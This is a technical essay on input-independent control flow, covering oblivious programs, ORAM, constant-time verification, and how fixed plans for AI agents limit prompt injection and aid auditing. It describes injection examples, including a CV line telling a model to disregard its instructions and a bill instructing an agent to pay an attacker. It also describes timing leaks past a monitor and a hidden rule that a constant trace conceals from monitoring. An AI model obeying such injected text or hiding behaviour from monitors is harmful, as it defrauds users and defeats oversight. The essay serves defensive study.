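# Input-independent control flow as a way to make AI components auditable

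## What it means to fix a program's control flow

Control flow is the order of a program's steps, including which branches it takes and how often its loops repeat. It is input-independent when the program carries out the same steps in the same order whatever data it receives. In most software, control flow depends on the data. A payroll program, for example, takes one branch for salaried staff and another for hourly staff, and it loops once per employee. Cryptographers write some of their code to avoid this dependence, because someone who can watch a program run can often infer the data from its steps. Since 2025, security researchers have applied a looser version of the idea to AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Their main worry is that someone who controls the data may be able to change the steps.

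The restriction also appeals to people who check AI systems, since a program with few possible runs is easier to examine than one with many. How much easier depends on what the designer has fixed, and writers use similar words for quite different things.

### Traces and data-oblivious programs

A trace is the record of what an observer can see as a program runs. *Memory Trace Oblivious Program Execution*, by Liu, Hicks and Shi, considers an observer such as a cloud company's employee, who has physical access to the machine and a tap on its memory bus. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses the program touches, so the trace is a sequence of reads, writes and instruction fetches. In the paper's example, a program finds the largest number in a secret list by scanning the list and writing to memory each time it meets a new maximum. An observer who sees writes when the scan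 reaches positions 1, 4 and 9, and none after that, knows that the largest number is at position 9 without seeing any of the numbers. Leaks like this, which come from how a computation runs rather than from its output, are called side channels.

A data-oblivious program closes the channel by having the same trace for every input of a given size. Writing |x| for the size of an input x, the condition is:

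for all inputs x and y with |x| = |y|, trace(x) = trace(y)

If the program uses random numbers, the two traces need only have the same probability distribution, according to *Efficient Oblivious Database Joins* (Krastnikov, Kerschbaum and Stebila, 2020). The traces may depend on input size because longer inputs generally take longer to process. Output size is harder to deal with, because a program can hide it only by padding every output to the maximum length. When two database tables of 1,000 rows each are matched, that maximum is a million rows. Krastnikov and colleagues judged this padding too inefficient and allowed the program to reveal the output length.

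The equation must also specify what an observer can see, and Krastnikov and colleagues grade programs on this basis. At their weakest level, only accesses to public memory have to match, and accesses to private memory may vary. At the next level, private memory is limited to a small constant amount, but the program may still branch on the data. Each branch sits at a different place in the machine code, so an observer of instruction fetches learns which one ran. At the strictest level, the program counter, the processor's pointer to the current instruction, passes through the same values for every input of the same length. According to *BLACKOUT* (2025), constant-time code, the form that cryptographers use, also requires each hardware instruction to take the same number of processor cycles whatever values it operates on.

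### Agents, scaffolds and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and predicts what text comes next, so by itself it can only write. An agent is a language model together with software, called the scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold feeds the model text, runs the tool calls that the model writes (such as an instruction to send an email), and determines what happens next. Many systems add a monitor, which inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block or flag them. In the formal model in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), the monitor stands between the agent and all its tools and allows or denies each call.

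The usual way to run an agent is a loop known as ReAct. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents that use websites. The model receives the user's goal and the latest page, then picks one action. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks again. Nobody can write down the agent's control flow in advance, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

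That makes the agent flexible but also exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in data so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database engine treat user input strictly as data. David C doubts that the same fix exists for language models, because they predict the next piece of text and have no internal boundary between instructions and data. In a reactive agent, the injected text arrives just as the model is choosing its next action. Chow and colleagues liken the result to an attacker running arbitrary code on someone else's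 machine.

Information also flows outward through an agent's steps. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, generated 4,000 agent runs for 1,000 invented users and had four language models infer facts about each user from the tool calls alone. The models succeeded 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% for guessing from base rates. The leak is modest, and most of the evidence came from the calls' arguments and results, but it shows that an ordinary agent's trace depends on private data.

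### Four grades of fixity

Designers can take more or less of this freedom away. The table sorts the options from the strictest to the loosest.

| Grade | Settled before the run | Left to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical trace | Everything that the observer can see | Values that the observer cannot see |
| 2. Fixed list | Which tools run, and in what order | The contents of each call |
| 3. Fixed program | Every branch, and a limit on every loop | Which branches run, how many turns a loop takes, the contents of each call |
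| 4. Reactive loop | The tools on offer, perhaps a step limit | Every choice of action |

Cryptographers call a program data-oblivious only if its trace is identical across inputs. Most AI designs that people describe as having fixed control flow are instead fixed lists or fixed programs.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a fixed list of calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Before reading the calendar, the model commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, though it can rewrite the body of the email. The paper's code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program, which may branch and loop.

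*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the fixed program more exactly as a control-flow plan, a program written in advance that determines which tools run, and in what order, based on what earlier tools returned. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves a plan derived from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can therefore determine which existing branch runs but cannot create a new one. Control-flow integrity is much weaker than obliviousness. A program with ten yes-or-no branches in a row can have 1,024 different traces and still have control-flow integrity, while a data-oblivious program has one trace per input size.

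CaMeL, a prominent compile-then-execute design, has a model write a complete Python program from the user's request before any outside data comes in. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even though every step is planned, such a program can leak a secret number if it contains a loop that fetches a web page once for each unit of that number, because anyone with the access log can count the fetches. The proposed remedies are to cap the loop, merge the fetches into one bulk request, or block state-changing calls while the loop runs (or ask the user to confirm them).

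Whether a fixed list counts as oblivious again depends on the observer. Somebody who sees only the names of the tools sees the same list every time, but the length of each email and the gaps between calls can vary. Dongol proves an example agent secure against an observer of messages but insecure against an observer of timing. In the example, a user approves the exact text of each reply that her agent sends, and each approval permits one message. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send a secret. The monitor blocks the attempt unless the secret is identical to the approved reply, so the attacker receives one message with the same words either way. But if the secret matches, the message goes out one step early, and an attacker with a clock learns that the secret equals the reply.

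Dongol's analysis excludes reactive agents, in which the model chooses every call. The method compares an agent under attack with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, and a reactive agent has no plan for the reference agent to run.

Commercial developers make a similar distinction in different terms. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a developer wrote beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow that chains prompts is usually a fixed list, and one that routes customer queries to different handlers is a fixed program. But a workflow can still contain reactive steps, because Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) allows each step to draw on an agent's own reasoning and tool use. A step that contains a reactive loop is reactive,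 even if the workflow around it is fixed.

### One task written three ways

Suppose a firm wants an agent that reads incoming invoices and pays those that come from approved payees and ask for less than $500. As a reactive loop the scaffold is short:

```
history = [user_request, tool_descriptions]
repeat
    action = model(history)
    if action = stop then exit
    result = run(action)
    add action and result to history
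```

Invoices and the $500 limit are mentioned only in the request, not in this code. The model reads the request in the same history as the text of every invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses nearly this situation, using a bill from the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test set for tool-using agents. The bill contains an instruction to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. If the model follows the instruction, the agent pays the attacker and then the bill. The reference agent sticks to a plan with a single payment command, so it makes at most one payment.

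Written as a fixed program, the task looks like this:

```
for file in first_50(list_invoices())
    inv = quarantined_model(read(file))     # returns payee and amount
    if inv.payee in APPROVED and inv.amount < 500 then
        pay(account_on_file(inv.payee), inv.amount)
```

The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value. An invoice for $4,900 payable to a stranger now fails the test in the third line, and the program has no other way to make a payment. Data still determines how many times the loop runs and which invoices pass, so anyone who counts the payments learns how many invoices qualified.

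A fixed list for the same job would have three calls: fetch the folder, have a quarantined model turn it into a table of payments, and submit that table. The order of the calls never varies, so the list is stricter than the program by the measure in the table above. But unless one of the calls enforces the $500 rule in ordinary code, the list is less safe, because applying the rule is left to the judgement of the model that fills in the payment table.

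The strictly oblivious version has no branches at all:

```
for i = 1 to 50
    inv = quarantined_model(slot[i])        # unused slots hold a blank page
    ok  = approved(inv.payee) * (inv.amount < 500)      # 1 or 0
    row[i] = (ok * account_number(inv.payee), ok * inv.amount)
submit(row[1..50])
```

Multiplying by `ok` turns every rejected or empty row into zeros, and the program always submits 50 rows. Earlier work uses the same techniques. Liu and colleagues pad a loop of secret length to a constant number of iterations, and *OblivIO* (2023) sends dummy messages where a program would otherwise send nothing. For the trace to be identical, the payee check must compare each name with the whole approved list instead of stopping at the first match. The quarantined model must also take the same time and return an answer of the same length for every page, which is not a safe assumption.

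If these conditions hold, a person watching the firm's encrypted traffic sees one message of the same size whether the firm owes money to three suppliers or forty. The bank still sees the zeros because it has to read the rows. The program always makes 50 model calls, so 47 of them process blank pages when the folder holds only three invoices. If the folder holds 51, one supplier has to wait for the next run.

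Fixing a program's control flow does not stop a forged invoice. If a fraudster sends a bill for $480 in the name of an approved payee, the branching program and the oblivious one both pay it. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation, as opposed to control-flow hijacking, and exclude it from what their own design protects against. In this example, the money still goes to the account that the firm has on file. If the program had copied the account number from the invoice, the fraudster could have collected the money. *SPA* (2026) notes that such an attack needs no malicious instruction, only a false value in the right place.

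### Four meanings of "auditable"

Advocates of fixed control flow often say that it makes a system auditable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the run and afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Both definitions rely on the record of a run, but much of what fixed control flow offers is available before the run starts, so it helps to separate four meanings of the word.

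An auditor may want to list a program's possible actions before it runs. She can tell from the text alone that the branching invoice program will make at most 50 payments, each under $500 and to an account on file, for a total of less than $25,000. The reactive loop could call any of its tools with any arguments and in any order, unless the tools themselves have limits.

An auditor can separately check actions against a policy, using either the program or the run record. Nian and colleagues consider machine-testable rules, such as requiring prior approval for a certain tool. They allow three verdicts: the run complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. One missing field is enough for the third verdict, however much else the log contains. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that a configuration shows what an agent could do, but only a run record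 shows what it did. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The settings include an approval step, but this does not prove that anyone approved the emails sent in March. The claim fails when one email is found to have a confirmation click in the agent's chat window but no matching permission on the server that issues permissions. A fixed program also needs run records, at least to show that it is the program the auditor read. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would be enough to settle a given claim.

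Exact replay depends more on recorded responses than on fixed control flow. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that models hosted by a provider give varying outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests together. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by storing every response from a model or tool and reusing the stored copy when the run is repeated. Such a log lets an auditor replay even a reactive agent exactly. She cannot count on replaying the fixed invoice program without one, since the quarantined model might read a smudged total as $480 today and $430 tomorrow.

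Fixed control flow explains only part of why a system did what it did. An auditor can clearly see from the invoice program that it left invoice 12 unpaid because the payee was not on the list, but not why the model read the smudge as $480. The Singapore document calls on developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Those logs preserve what the model wrote about its choice, which may differ from what produced the choice.

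## How ordinary programs are made data-oblivious, and at what price

Cryptographers use the tricks of the oblivious invoice program, such as multiplying by `ok` instead of branching, in code that handles secret keys. Each trick makes the program do work and then discard the result. This adds little work for a simple branch, but a lookup in a large table can take a million times as much work as an ordinary lookup, and much of the research has gone into reducing the work that lookups take.

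### Branches and loops

Suppose a program sets b to x when a condition holds and to y when it does not. To remove the branch, the programmer stores the condition as a number c, equal to 1 or 0, and writes:

b = c·x + (1 − c)·y

If c is 1, the second term is 0 and b becomes x. If c is 0, the first term is 0 and b becomes y. The program computes both terms either way, so its steps do not depend on c. Cryptographic libraries usually do the same with a mask, a number whose bits are all 1s or all 0s, which keeps one value and sets the other to 0.

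The two arms of an if-statement often change different variables. Blanton (2025), in *Protecting Data during Computation IV*, converts the statement "if a < 0 then b = d, else d = b" as follows:

```
c  = (a < 0)                # 1 or 0
b1 = d
d1 = b
b  = c*b1 + (1-c)*b
d  = c*d  + (1-c)*d1
```

If b starts at 5 and d at 8, both end at 8 when a is negative and at 5 otherwise. The program writes to both variables every time, even when the new value equals the old one.

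A converted branch takes as much computation as both of its arms together. Ten branches in a row mean running 20 arms instead of 10, an acceptable increase for most programs. Nesting increases the work much faster. Ten levels of nested branches can lead to 1,024 different endings, and the converted program computes all of them to use one. The unused arm must also be safe to run. If the original program checks that x is not zero before dividing by x, the converted program divides either way, so the programmer has to supply a safe divisor for when x is zero, even though that result is discarded.

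A program cannot use arithmetic to take back a message it has already sent. *OblivIO* therefore has the unchosen arm send dummy messages, but these multiply when the recipient also runs oblivious code. In the paper's example, two programs reply to each other, and each has a branch in which both arms send one message. Every message that arrives, genuine or dummy, produces two more. After 20 exchanges, the latest round contains 1,048,576 messages, of which one is genuine. The *OblivIO* language therefore requires programmers to declare a budget for each channel and rejects programs that could exceed it.

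Loops need a limit that does not depend on the secret. Blanton describes two ways to handle a loop whose length is private. The program can reveal one bit after each iteration to indicate whether the loop continues, which lets an observer count the iterations. Or it can run to a public upper bound, with the extra iterations doing nothing. *OCTAL*, by Tiruye, Biernacki and Austin, describes a compiler that treats early exits similarly. It gives each function a hidden flag, sets the flag where the original program would have returned, and makes every later statement depend on it. The function still runs to its last line, but nothing after the flag is set changes the result.

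### Comparing a 16-byte secret

A server that checks a 16-byte access code might compare it with the right one like this:

```
for i = 0 to 15
    if guess[i] ≠ secret[i] then return false
return true
```

The function is correct and fast, since it nearly always rejects a random wrong guess at the first byte. But the number of times the loop runs reveals how many leading bytes were correct. An attacker who can measure this tries the 256 possible values of the first byte until one makes the loop run a second time, then moves on to the next byte. She needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas without the leak she would have to search 2^128 possible codes. Noise forces her to repeat each measurement, perhaps thousands of times, but the attack is still easy.

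The constant-time version has no early exit:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15
    diff = diff OR (guess[i] XOR secret[i])
return (diff = 0)
```

XOR gives zero only when two bytes are equal, and OR leaves any 1 bit already in `diff` in place, so `diff` ends at zero only if all 16 bytes match. The function always makes 16 comparisons, which is about 16 times as many as before for a wrong guess and no more for a correct one. The extra comparisons take a few billionths of a second on a modern processor, which is why this defence is uncontroversial.

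### One lookup among 1,048,576 records

When an ordinary program looks up record 700,000, it accesses that record's address directly, so an observer of memory addresses learns which record was looked up. The simplest defence is to read every record in order and keep the right one by masking. One lookup in a table of 1,048,576 (2^20) records then takes 1,048,576 reads.

Oblivious RAM avoids most of this overhead by moving the data around. Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced the idea, and *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) presents a version simple enough to fit in 16 lines of pseudocode. A client stores its records on a server it does not trust. The server's storage forms a binary tree, and each node is a bucket with room for a few encrypted records, typically four. The client assigns each record to a random leaf and keeps a private list of the assignments, called the position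 map. A record can sit in any bucket on the path from the root to its leaf.

To read a record, the client looks up its leaf in the position map and assigns the record to a new random leaf. It downloads every bucket on the old path into a small private store called the stash and reads the record it wants. Then it writes the path back, placing each stashed record as far down as that record's own leaf allows and filling the gaps with dummies. It re-encrypts everything, so the server cannot tell which records have moved. Records that do not fit stay in the stash for a later access.

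The server sees a request for one random path each time. If the client requests the same record twice, the second path is independent of the first, because the record changed leaves in between. The traces of two runs therefore differ but have the same probability distribution. The design does not hide when or how often the client makes requests.

With 20 levels and four records to a bucket, a path holds 80 blocks. The client reads all 80 and writes them back, transferring 160 blocks in total. It must also store the position map, which takes 20 bits per record, or about 2.6 megabytes in all. A client without that much private memory can put the map in a second, smaller oblivious RAM on the server, put that one's map in a third, and so on.

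| Method | Blocks moved for one lookup | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct index | 1 | The record's address |
| Full scan | 1,048,576 | The whole table, in order |
| Path ORAM, map held by the client | 160 | One random path |
| Path ORAM, map held on the server | Up to 4,000 | Several random paths |

The last figure comes from a bound of 10(log N)² that Stefanov and colleagues proved, though they found lower overhead in practice. Scanning is better for small tables, though, because a table of 16 entries takes 16 reads to scan but 32 block transfers by the Path ORAM formula.

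Signal, the messaging app, has used both methods on a large scale. Its servers tell users which of their contacts have accounts, and the company does not want to know who those contacts are. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022) compares the number of steps needed to look up a number among a billion phone numbers. An ordinary binary search takes about 30 steps, a full scan takes a billion, and a binary search through Path ORAM takes about 1,800, because each of the 30 steps reads 30 buckets and writes 30 back. The Path ORAM figure excludes the work of deciding where to put the records. According to *EnigMap* (Tinoco, Gao and Shi, 2023), Signal ran the service on 500 servers when it used scans and on six after it switched to ORAM. That reduction is far smaller than the reduction in steps, partly because Signal was already batching requests so that a single scan could answer many of them.

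### Sorting with a fixed network

Familiar sorting methods such as quicksort use the results of earlier comparisons to choose what to compare next. A sorting network instead follows a list of comparisons drawn up in advance. Each comparison looks at two fixed positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order, using the arithmetic selection described above. Five comparisons sort any four items: positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Starting from 7, 2, 9, 4, the first two comparisons give 2, 7, 4, 9, the next two change nothing, and the last gives 2, 4, 7, 9.

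Blanton's example of a practical design is the bitonic network, which needs on the order of n(log n)² comparisons to sort n items. For 1,048,576 items it makes about 110 million comparisons, while merge sort, a standard method that is not oblivious, makes about 20 million at most. This fivefold increase is modest compared with the extra work of a full scan. Binary search and graph algorithms are harder to convert because each result determines where they look next.

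Sorting networks also show how fixed control flow can make a program easier to check. If a network correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s, then it correctly sorts every list, by a standard theorem called the zero-one principle. A 16-item network can therefore be tested exhaustively with 65,536 inputs. The principle doesn't apply to sorting programs in general, and 16 distinct items have almost 21 trillion possible orders.

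### The general price

Theorists have shown that these techniques extend to every program with a time limit, and have found how much overhead the conversion must add.

The oldest result concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape through a moving head. A Turing machine is oblivious if its head is in the same position at each moment for all inputs. A crude way to make a machine oblivious is to mark the head's intended position on the tape and sweep the whole tape at every step to find the mark, which turns a run of T steps into about T² steps. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, proved that an oblivious machine with two tapes can do the same work in O(T log T) steps, meaning at most a constant multiple of T log T. For a run of a million steps, log T is about 20.

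The usual textbook construction keeps the head near one spot and moves the data past it. It divides the tape into zones that double in size with distance from the head and reshuffles each zone on a fixed timetable, large zones rarely and small ones often. Each zone size adds a roughly constant amount of work per step, and there are about log T sizes, so the slowdown is a factor of about log T. Pippenger and Fischer also found a task for which an oblivious machine cannot avoid this slowdown if it has to produce its output as the input arrives.

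Once the head's movements are fixed, each step of the machine can be replaced by a small group of logic gates with known connections to earlier steps. An oblivious machine that runs for T steps can therefore be converted into a circuit of O(T) gates, a theorem stated in *oblivious turing machines and a crock* (2009). The circuit has no branches or loops, and every gate is evaluated on every input.

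Oblivious RAM is the corresponding conversion for real computers, which can jump to any address in memory. Larsen and Nielsen's *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!* describes two earlier results by Goldreich and Ostrovsky. They showed how to convert any program with an overhead per memory access of some fixed power of log n, where n is the number of memory blocks. They also proved that the overhead must be at least proportional to log n, but only for designs that shuffle blocks around without encoding them in some cleverer way, and only for security against an observer with unlimited computing power. Larsen and Nielsen proved the bound without either condition for designs that must answer each request as it arrives.

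Their proof lays out a sequence of requests as the leaves of a binary tree. At any node, the requests on the right may read exactly what the requests on the left wrote. Many of the memory accesses on the right must then return to places that the left half used, to retrieve that information. An observer can count these accesses, so the count must be high for every sequence, because a lower count for some sequences would reveal something about the requests. The same reasoning applies at each of the tree's levels, of which there are about log n.

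The lower bound depends on the client's private memory, and a client that can hold the whole dataset needs no server and has no overhead. The bound also assumes that the server only stores blocks and does not compute on the client's behalf. Within those limits, *Oblivious RAM with Worst-Case Logarithmic Overhead* (Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, 2021) settles the question by giving a design whose overhead on every access matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

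### Verifying a program by comparing two runs

A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public data but different secrets produce the same trace. An auditor can't tell from one run whether a program has this property, because any single trace could be the one that all inputs share. She needs to know that no such pair of runs would ever diverge.

*Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a problem for existing software checkers. Its tool, ct-verif, takes a program and builds a second program that simulates two runs of the first side by side. The second program asserts at every branch that both runs go the same way, and at every memory access that both use the same address. The original program is constant-time exactly when no assertion can fail, which a checker can try to prove. In the access-code example with the early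 exit, an assertion fails at the first byte if the guess starts with 41 and the two secrets start with 41 and 42, because one run goes on to the second byte while the other returns.

Checking two runs at once would normally take a lot of computation, because a program with 1,024 possible paths has over a million pairs of paths. But a program fails the test as soon as two runs take different paths, so ct-verif only has to consider the 1,024 pairs in which both runs take the same path. Almeida and colleagues argue that the rule's strictness makes automatic proof feasible. A looser rule, such as requiring the total running time to stay within a narrow range, would be easier for programmers to follow but much harder to verify.

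The ct-verif tool allows harmless leaks by letting users declare certain results public. For example, a function in the NaCl library checks whether an encrypted message is authentic and, if it is not, returns without decrypting it. This early return depends on the secret key, but the sender will find out anyway that the message failed the check.

Human review is a poor substitute for automated verification. Soon after Amazon released its s2n library, the developers had to patch a timing flaw, and then a second one that the first patch had introduced. Almeida and colleagues note that both had survived extensive review and testing. Cai, Song and Chen (2024) report in *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* that a later verifier, CT-Prover, found new flaws in two more libraries, and that the libraries' developers confirmed them.

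Other tools run the program on a sample of secrets and compare the runs. One, dudect, times the runs and looks for statistical differences, but timing is noisy, and *DALC-CT* (2026) argues that such measurements catch only large leaks. *DALC-CT* instead compares the sequences of instructions the processor executes, which removes the noise. It cannot directly detect effects inside the processor, such as changes in the cache. Like any test on samples, it can find a leak but cannot prove that there is none.

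### How compilers and processors undo the property

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs. Compilers are designed to make programs fast, and the popular ones do not distinguish secret data from other data. If a compiler detects that some elaborate arithmetic is equivalent to an if-statement, it may replace the arithmetic with a branch.

*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain et al., 2024) measured how often this happens by compiling eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM, the two most common open-source compilers. Of the 5,716 resulting programs, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did. These figures may include a few flaws that were already in the source code, which the team tried to exclude, partly with a hand-made list. The study also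 probably missed some leaks because it compared only eight runs per test.

The affected libraries include HACL*, whose developers had formally proved its source code free of such leaks. For two types of processor, several versions of LLVM turned a mask that one HACL* function uses to select between two values into a branch, at every optimisation level except the lowest. The proof was correct, but it covered only the source code, not the compiled code that the processor runs. LLVM also added a branch to a routine in the BearSSL library that compares a 32-byte secret with a constant, one byte at a time and with no early exit, much like the constant-time function above.

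Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced the loss of constant-time behavior to individual compiler steps. In BearSSL's code for RSA encryption, a loop reads a whole table and keeps one entry by masking. LLVM first rewrites the mask as a "select" operation, which is still safe. Because the selection does not change during the inner loop, a later step moves it outside that loop and turns it into a branch that skips the inner loop for unwanted entries. When Geimer and Maurice switched that step off, another introduced a branch while converting the loop to process several numbers at once. When they switched that off too, a third introduced a branch because the compiler estimated that it would be faster than a conditional move. Disabling all three steps made the program constant-time again.

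In Geimer and Maurice's tests, turning off a handful of such steps in each compiler removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time code. The average slowdown was small, between 0.4% and 3.3%, but they warn that other steps might cause leaks in code they did not examine. A more direct remedy is to let programmers tell the compiler not to turn a selection into a branch. Earlier attempts to add such a feature to LLVM lapsed, but Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new one, which takes the form of a built-in function.

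The processor can make a program's behavior depend on secret data even when the compiler has kept the program data-oblivious. On many chips, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Speculative execution is a subtler problem. The processor predicts which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded instructions have already changed what is in the cache. For example, a program may check that a position lies within an array before reading it, which is allowed because the check involves only public data. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it may run code that should have been skipped, read a secret from beyond the end of the array, and use that secret as an address.

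Ordinary constant-time verification misses such leaks because it assumes that instructions run in order. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) presents a way to reuse the existing tools. The method rewrites the program so that the processor's wrong guesses become explicit steps of an ordinary sequential program, which can then be checked for leaks in the usual way. Programmers have more work to do to pass this check, because the code must also be safe along paths that its logic rules out.

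A proof that source code is constant-time covers neither the compiler nor the chip, and a new version of either can invalidate a result obtained on the old one. An auditor who is told that a program is constant-time therefore needs to ask whether the claim is about the source code or the compiled program, and which compiler and chip it applies to.

### Fixed control flow for the sake of checking

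Engineers in other fields restrict control flow to make sure, before a program runs, that it will finish, stay within its memory, or meet a deadline, rather than to keep data secret. Most of them allow branches that depend on data and mainly restrict loops.

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core to filter network traffic or collect statistics. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so Linux first passes each program through a verifier. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program, tracks the range of values each variable could hold, and rejects the program if any path might touch forbidden memory or fail to end. It accepted no loops until 2019, when it began to allow those it can prove will terminate, within a limit of one million examined instructions. Programmers regularly complain that it rejects safe programs because it cannot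 prove that they are safe. Its guarantee also depends on its own code being correct, and security researchers have found exploitable errors in that code more than once.

Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote ten rules for safety-critical code in 2006. The first bans jumps to arbitrary lines and functions that call themselves. The second requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can prove without running the program. For example, a loop that walks a linked list has to count its steps and report an error if the count passes a maximum. The list can still be any length up to that maximum, and the program can branch on the list's contents. In the terms of the earlier table, Holzmann's rules and the eBPF verifier both require fixed programs but not identical traces.

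Peter Puschner and Alan Burns proposed single-path code in the early 2000s for real-time systems, such as engine controllers, whose designers must know the longest time a program could take. With many branches, finding the slowest path is hard. Puschner and Burns removed the branches with the same kind of conversion that cryptographers use, leaving one path for all inputs. On hardware with predictable timing, an engineer can find the longest time by measuring a single run. However, the conversion increases that time because the program must run both arms of a branch. If one arm takes 10 microseconds and the other 90, the original program needs at most 90 and the single-path version always needs about 100.

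### What an identical trace cannot show

Pippenger and Fischer's theorem shows that every computation with a known time limit has an oblivious version that gives the same outputs. If no limit is known, the programmer has to impose one, and runs that would have exceeded it end without an answer. The theorem also covers programs that are malicious, mistaken or impossible to follow, so we learn little about a program from the fact that it is oblivious.

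Suppose someone hides a rule in a payment program, so that the money goes to her own account whenever the reference line contains a certain phrase. With a branch, an observer could at least see the program take an unusual path on the day the phrase arrives. The oblivious version computes

payee = c·(her account) + (1 − c)·(the supplier's account)

where c is 1 if the phrase is present. Its trace on that day is the same as on any other. An auditor who reads the code may find the rule in either version, but one who monitors traces has lost her only clue, because the conversion exists to remove exactly that kind of clue.

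A more general case is an interpreter, a program that takes another program as data and runs it. An oblivious interpreter produces the same trace for all programs of a given length and time limit, whether they add up invoices or encrypt the user's files for ransom. The programs behave differently because the data differs, while the steps stay the same. Similarly, a neural network can do the same multiplications for every input, with its weights determining how it behaves.

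The auditor's assurance about the invoice program came from its limits on the number and size of payments. Those limits apply to both the branching and oblivious versions. Without them, the oblivious version could empty the account while still producing a constant trace.

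## Fixed and input-dependent computation inside a language model

The core of a typical language model has no branches that depend on the text, so it does the same arithmetic for a recipe as for a legal opinion. Cryptographers work hard to give their code this property to protect secrets. Language models already have most of it because their designers wanted speed, and graphics processors work fastest when they apply the same operations to large blocks of numbers.

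### One forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass, it computes the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far. The listing below shows this pass for a dense transformer, the standard design in which every layer uses all its weights for every token. The listing omits some rescaling steps and shows only one attention calculation per layer, whereas real models run many in parallel.

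```
for i = 1 to n
    x[i] = embedding[token[i]]                # a list of d numbers
for layer = 1 to L                            # each layer has its own weights
    for i = 1 to n
        q[i], k[i], v[i] = x[i]*Wq, x[i]*Wk, x[i]*Wv
    for i = 1 to n
        a = softmax(q[i]·k[1], ..., q[i]·k[i])
        x[i] = x[i] + (a[1]*v[1] + ... + a[i]*v[i]) * Wo
    for i = 1 to n
        x[i] = x[i] + relu(x[i]*Wup) * Wdown
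return softmax(x[n]*Wout)
```

The names beginning with W are weight matrices, which stay the same after training. Every loop runs to n, the number of tokens, or to L, the number of layers, and the code has no if-statements. The function `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero, which a processor can do without a branch. Two prompts of 500 tokens therefore go through the same matrix multiplications in the same order.

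Tokens influence one another in the attention step of each layer. For each token, the model scores every token up to and including that one, and softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. In "The invoice from Hale is late, so pay it", the fraction for "invoice" might be 0.9 when the model processes "it", and the other words would share the remaining 0.1. In another sentence the large fraction falls elsewhere, but the program still computes every score and multiplies every value by its fraction. This resembles the oblivious full scan of a table, except that attention blends the values instead of keeping only one.

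The one exception in the listing is its second line, which fetches a row of the embedding table from an address that depends on the token. Someone who can watch the machine's memory accesses could learn the token from that address. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack of this kind and notes that a model can avoid it by computing the row instead of looking it up.

Timing is almost as regular as the order of steps. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) treat the time a dense model takes to process a batch of requests as depending only on the number of requests and their lengths, plus noise. They found that this holds only approximately, because a chip that has just been idle runs faster for a while. A dense forward pass therefore comes close to the strictest grade in the earlier table, which requires an identical trace for every input of the same length.

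### Why the fixed steps explain so little

An auditor could read the listing in a few minutes and learn almost nothing about what the model will do. The listing is like the oblivious interpreter described earlier, and the weights are the program it runs.

In the invoice program, the $500 limit was a comparison on a particular line of code. If a user gives a language model the same limit in a prompt, the comparison happens somewhere in the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from the text and its weights. No line of code corresponds to the comparison, and the model performs the same steps whether it approves or refuses the payment.

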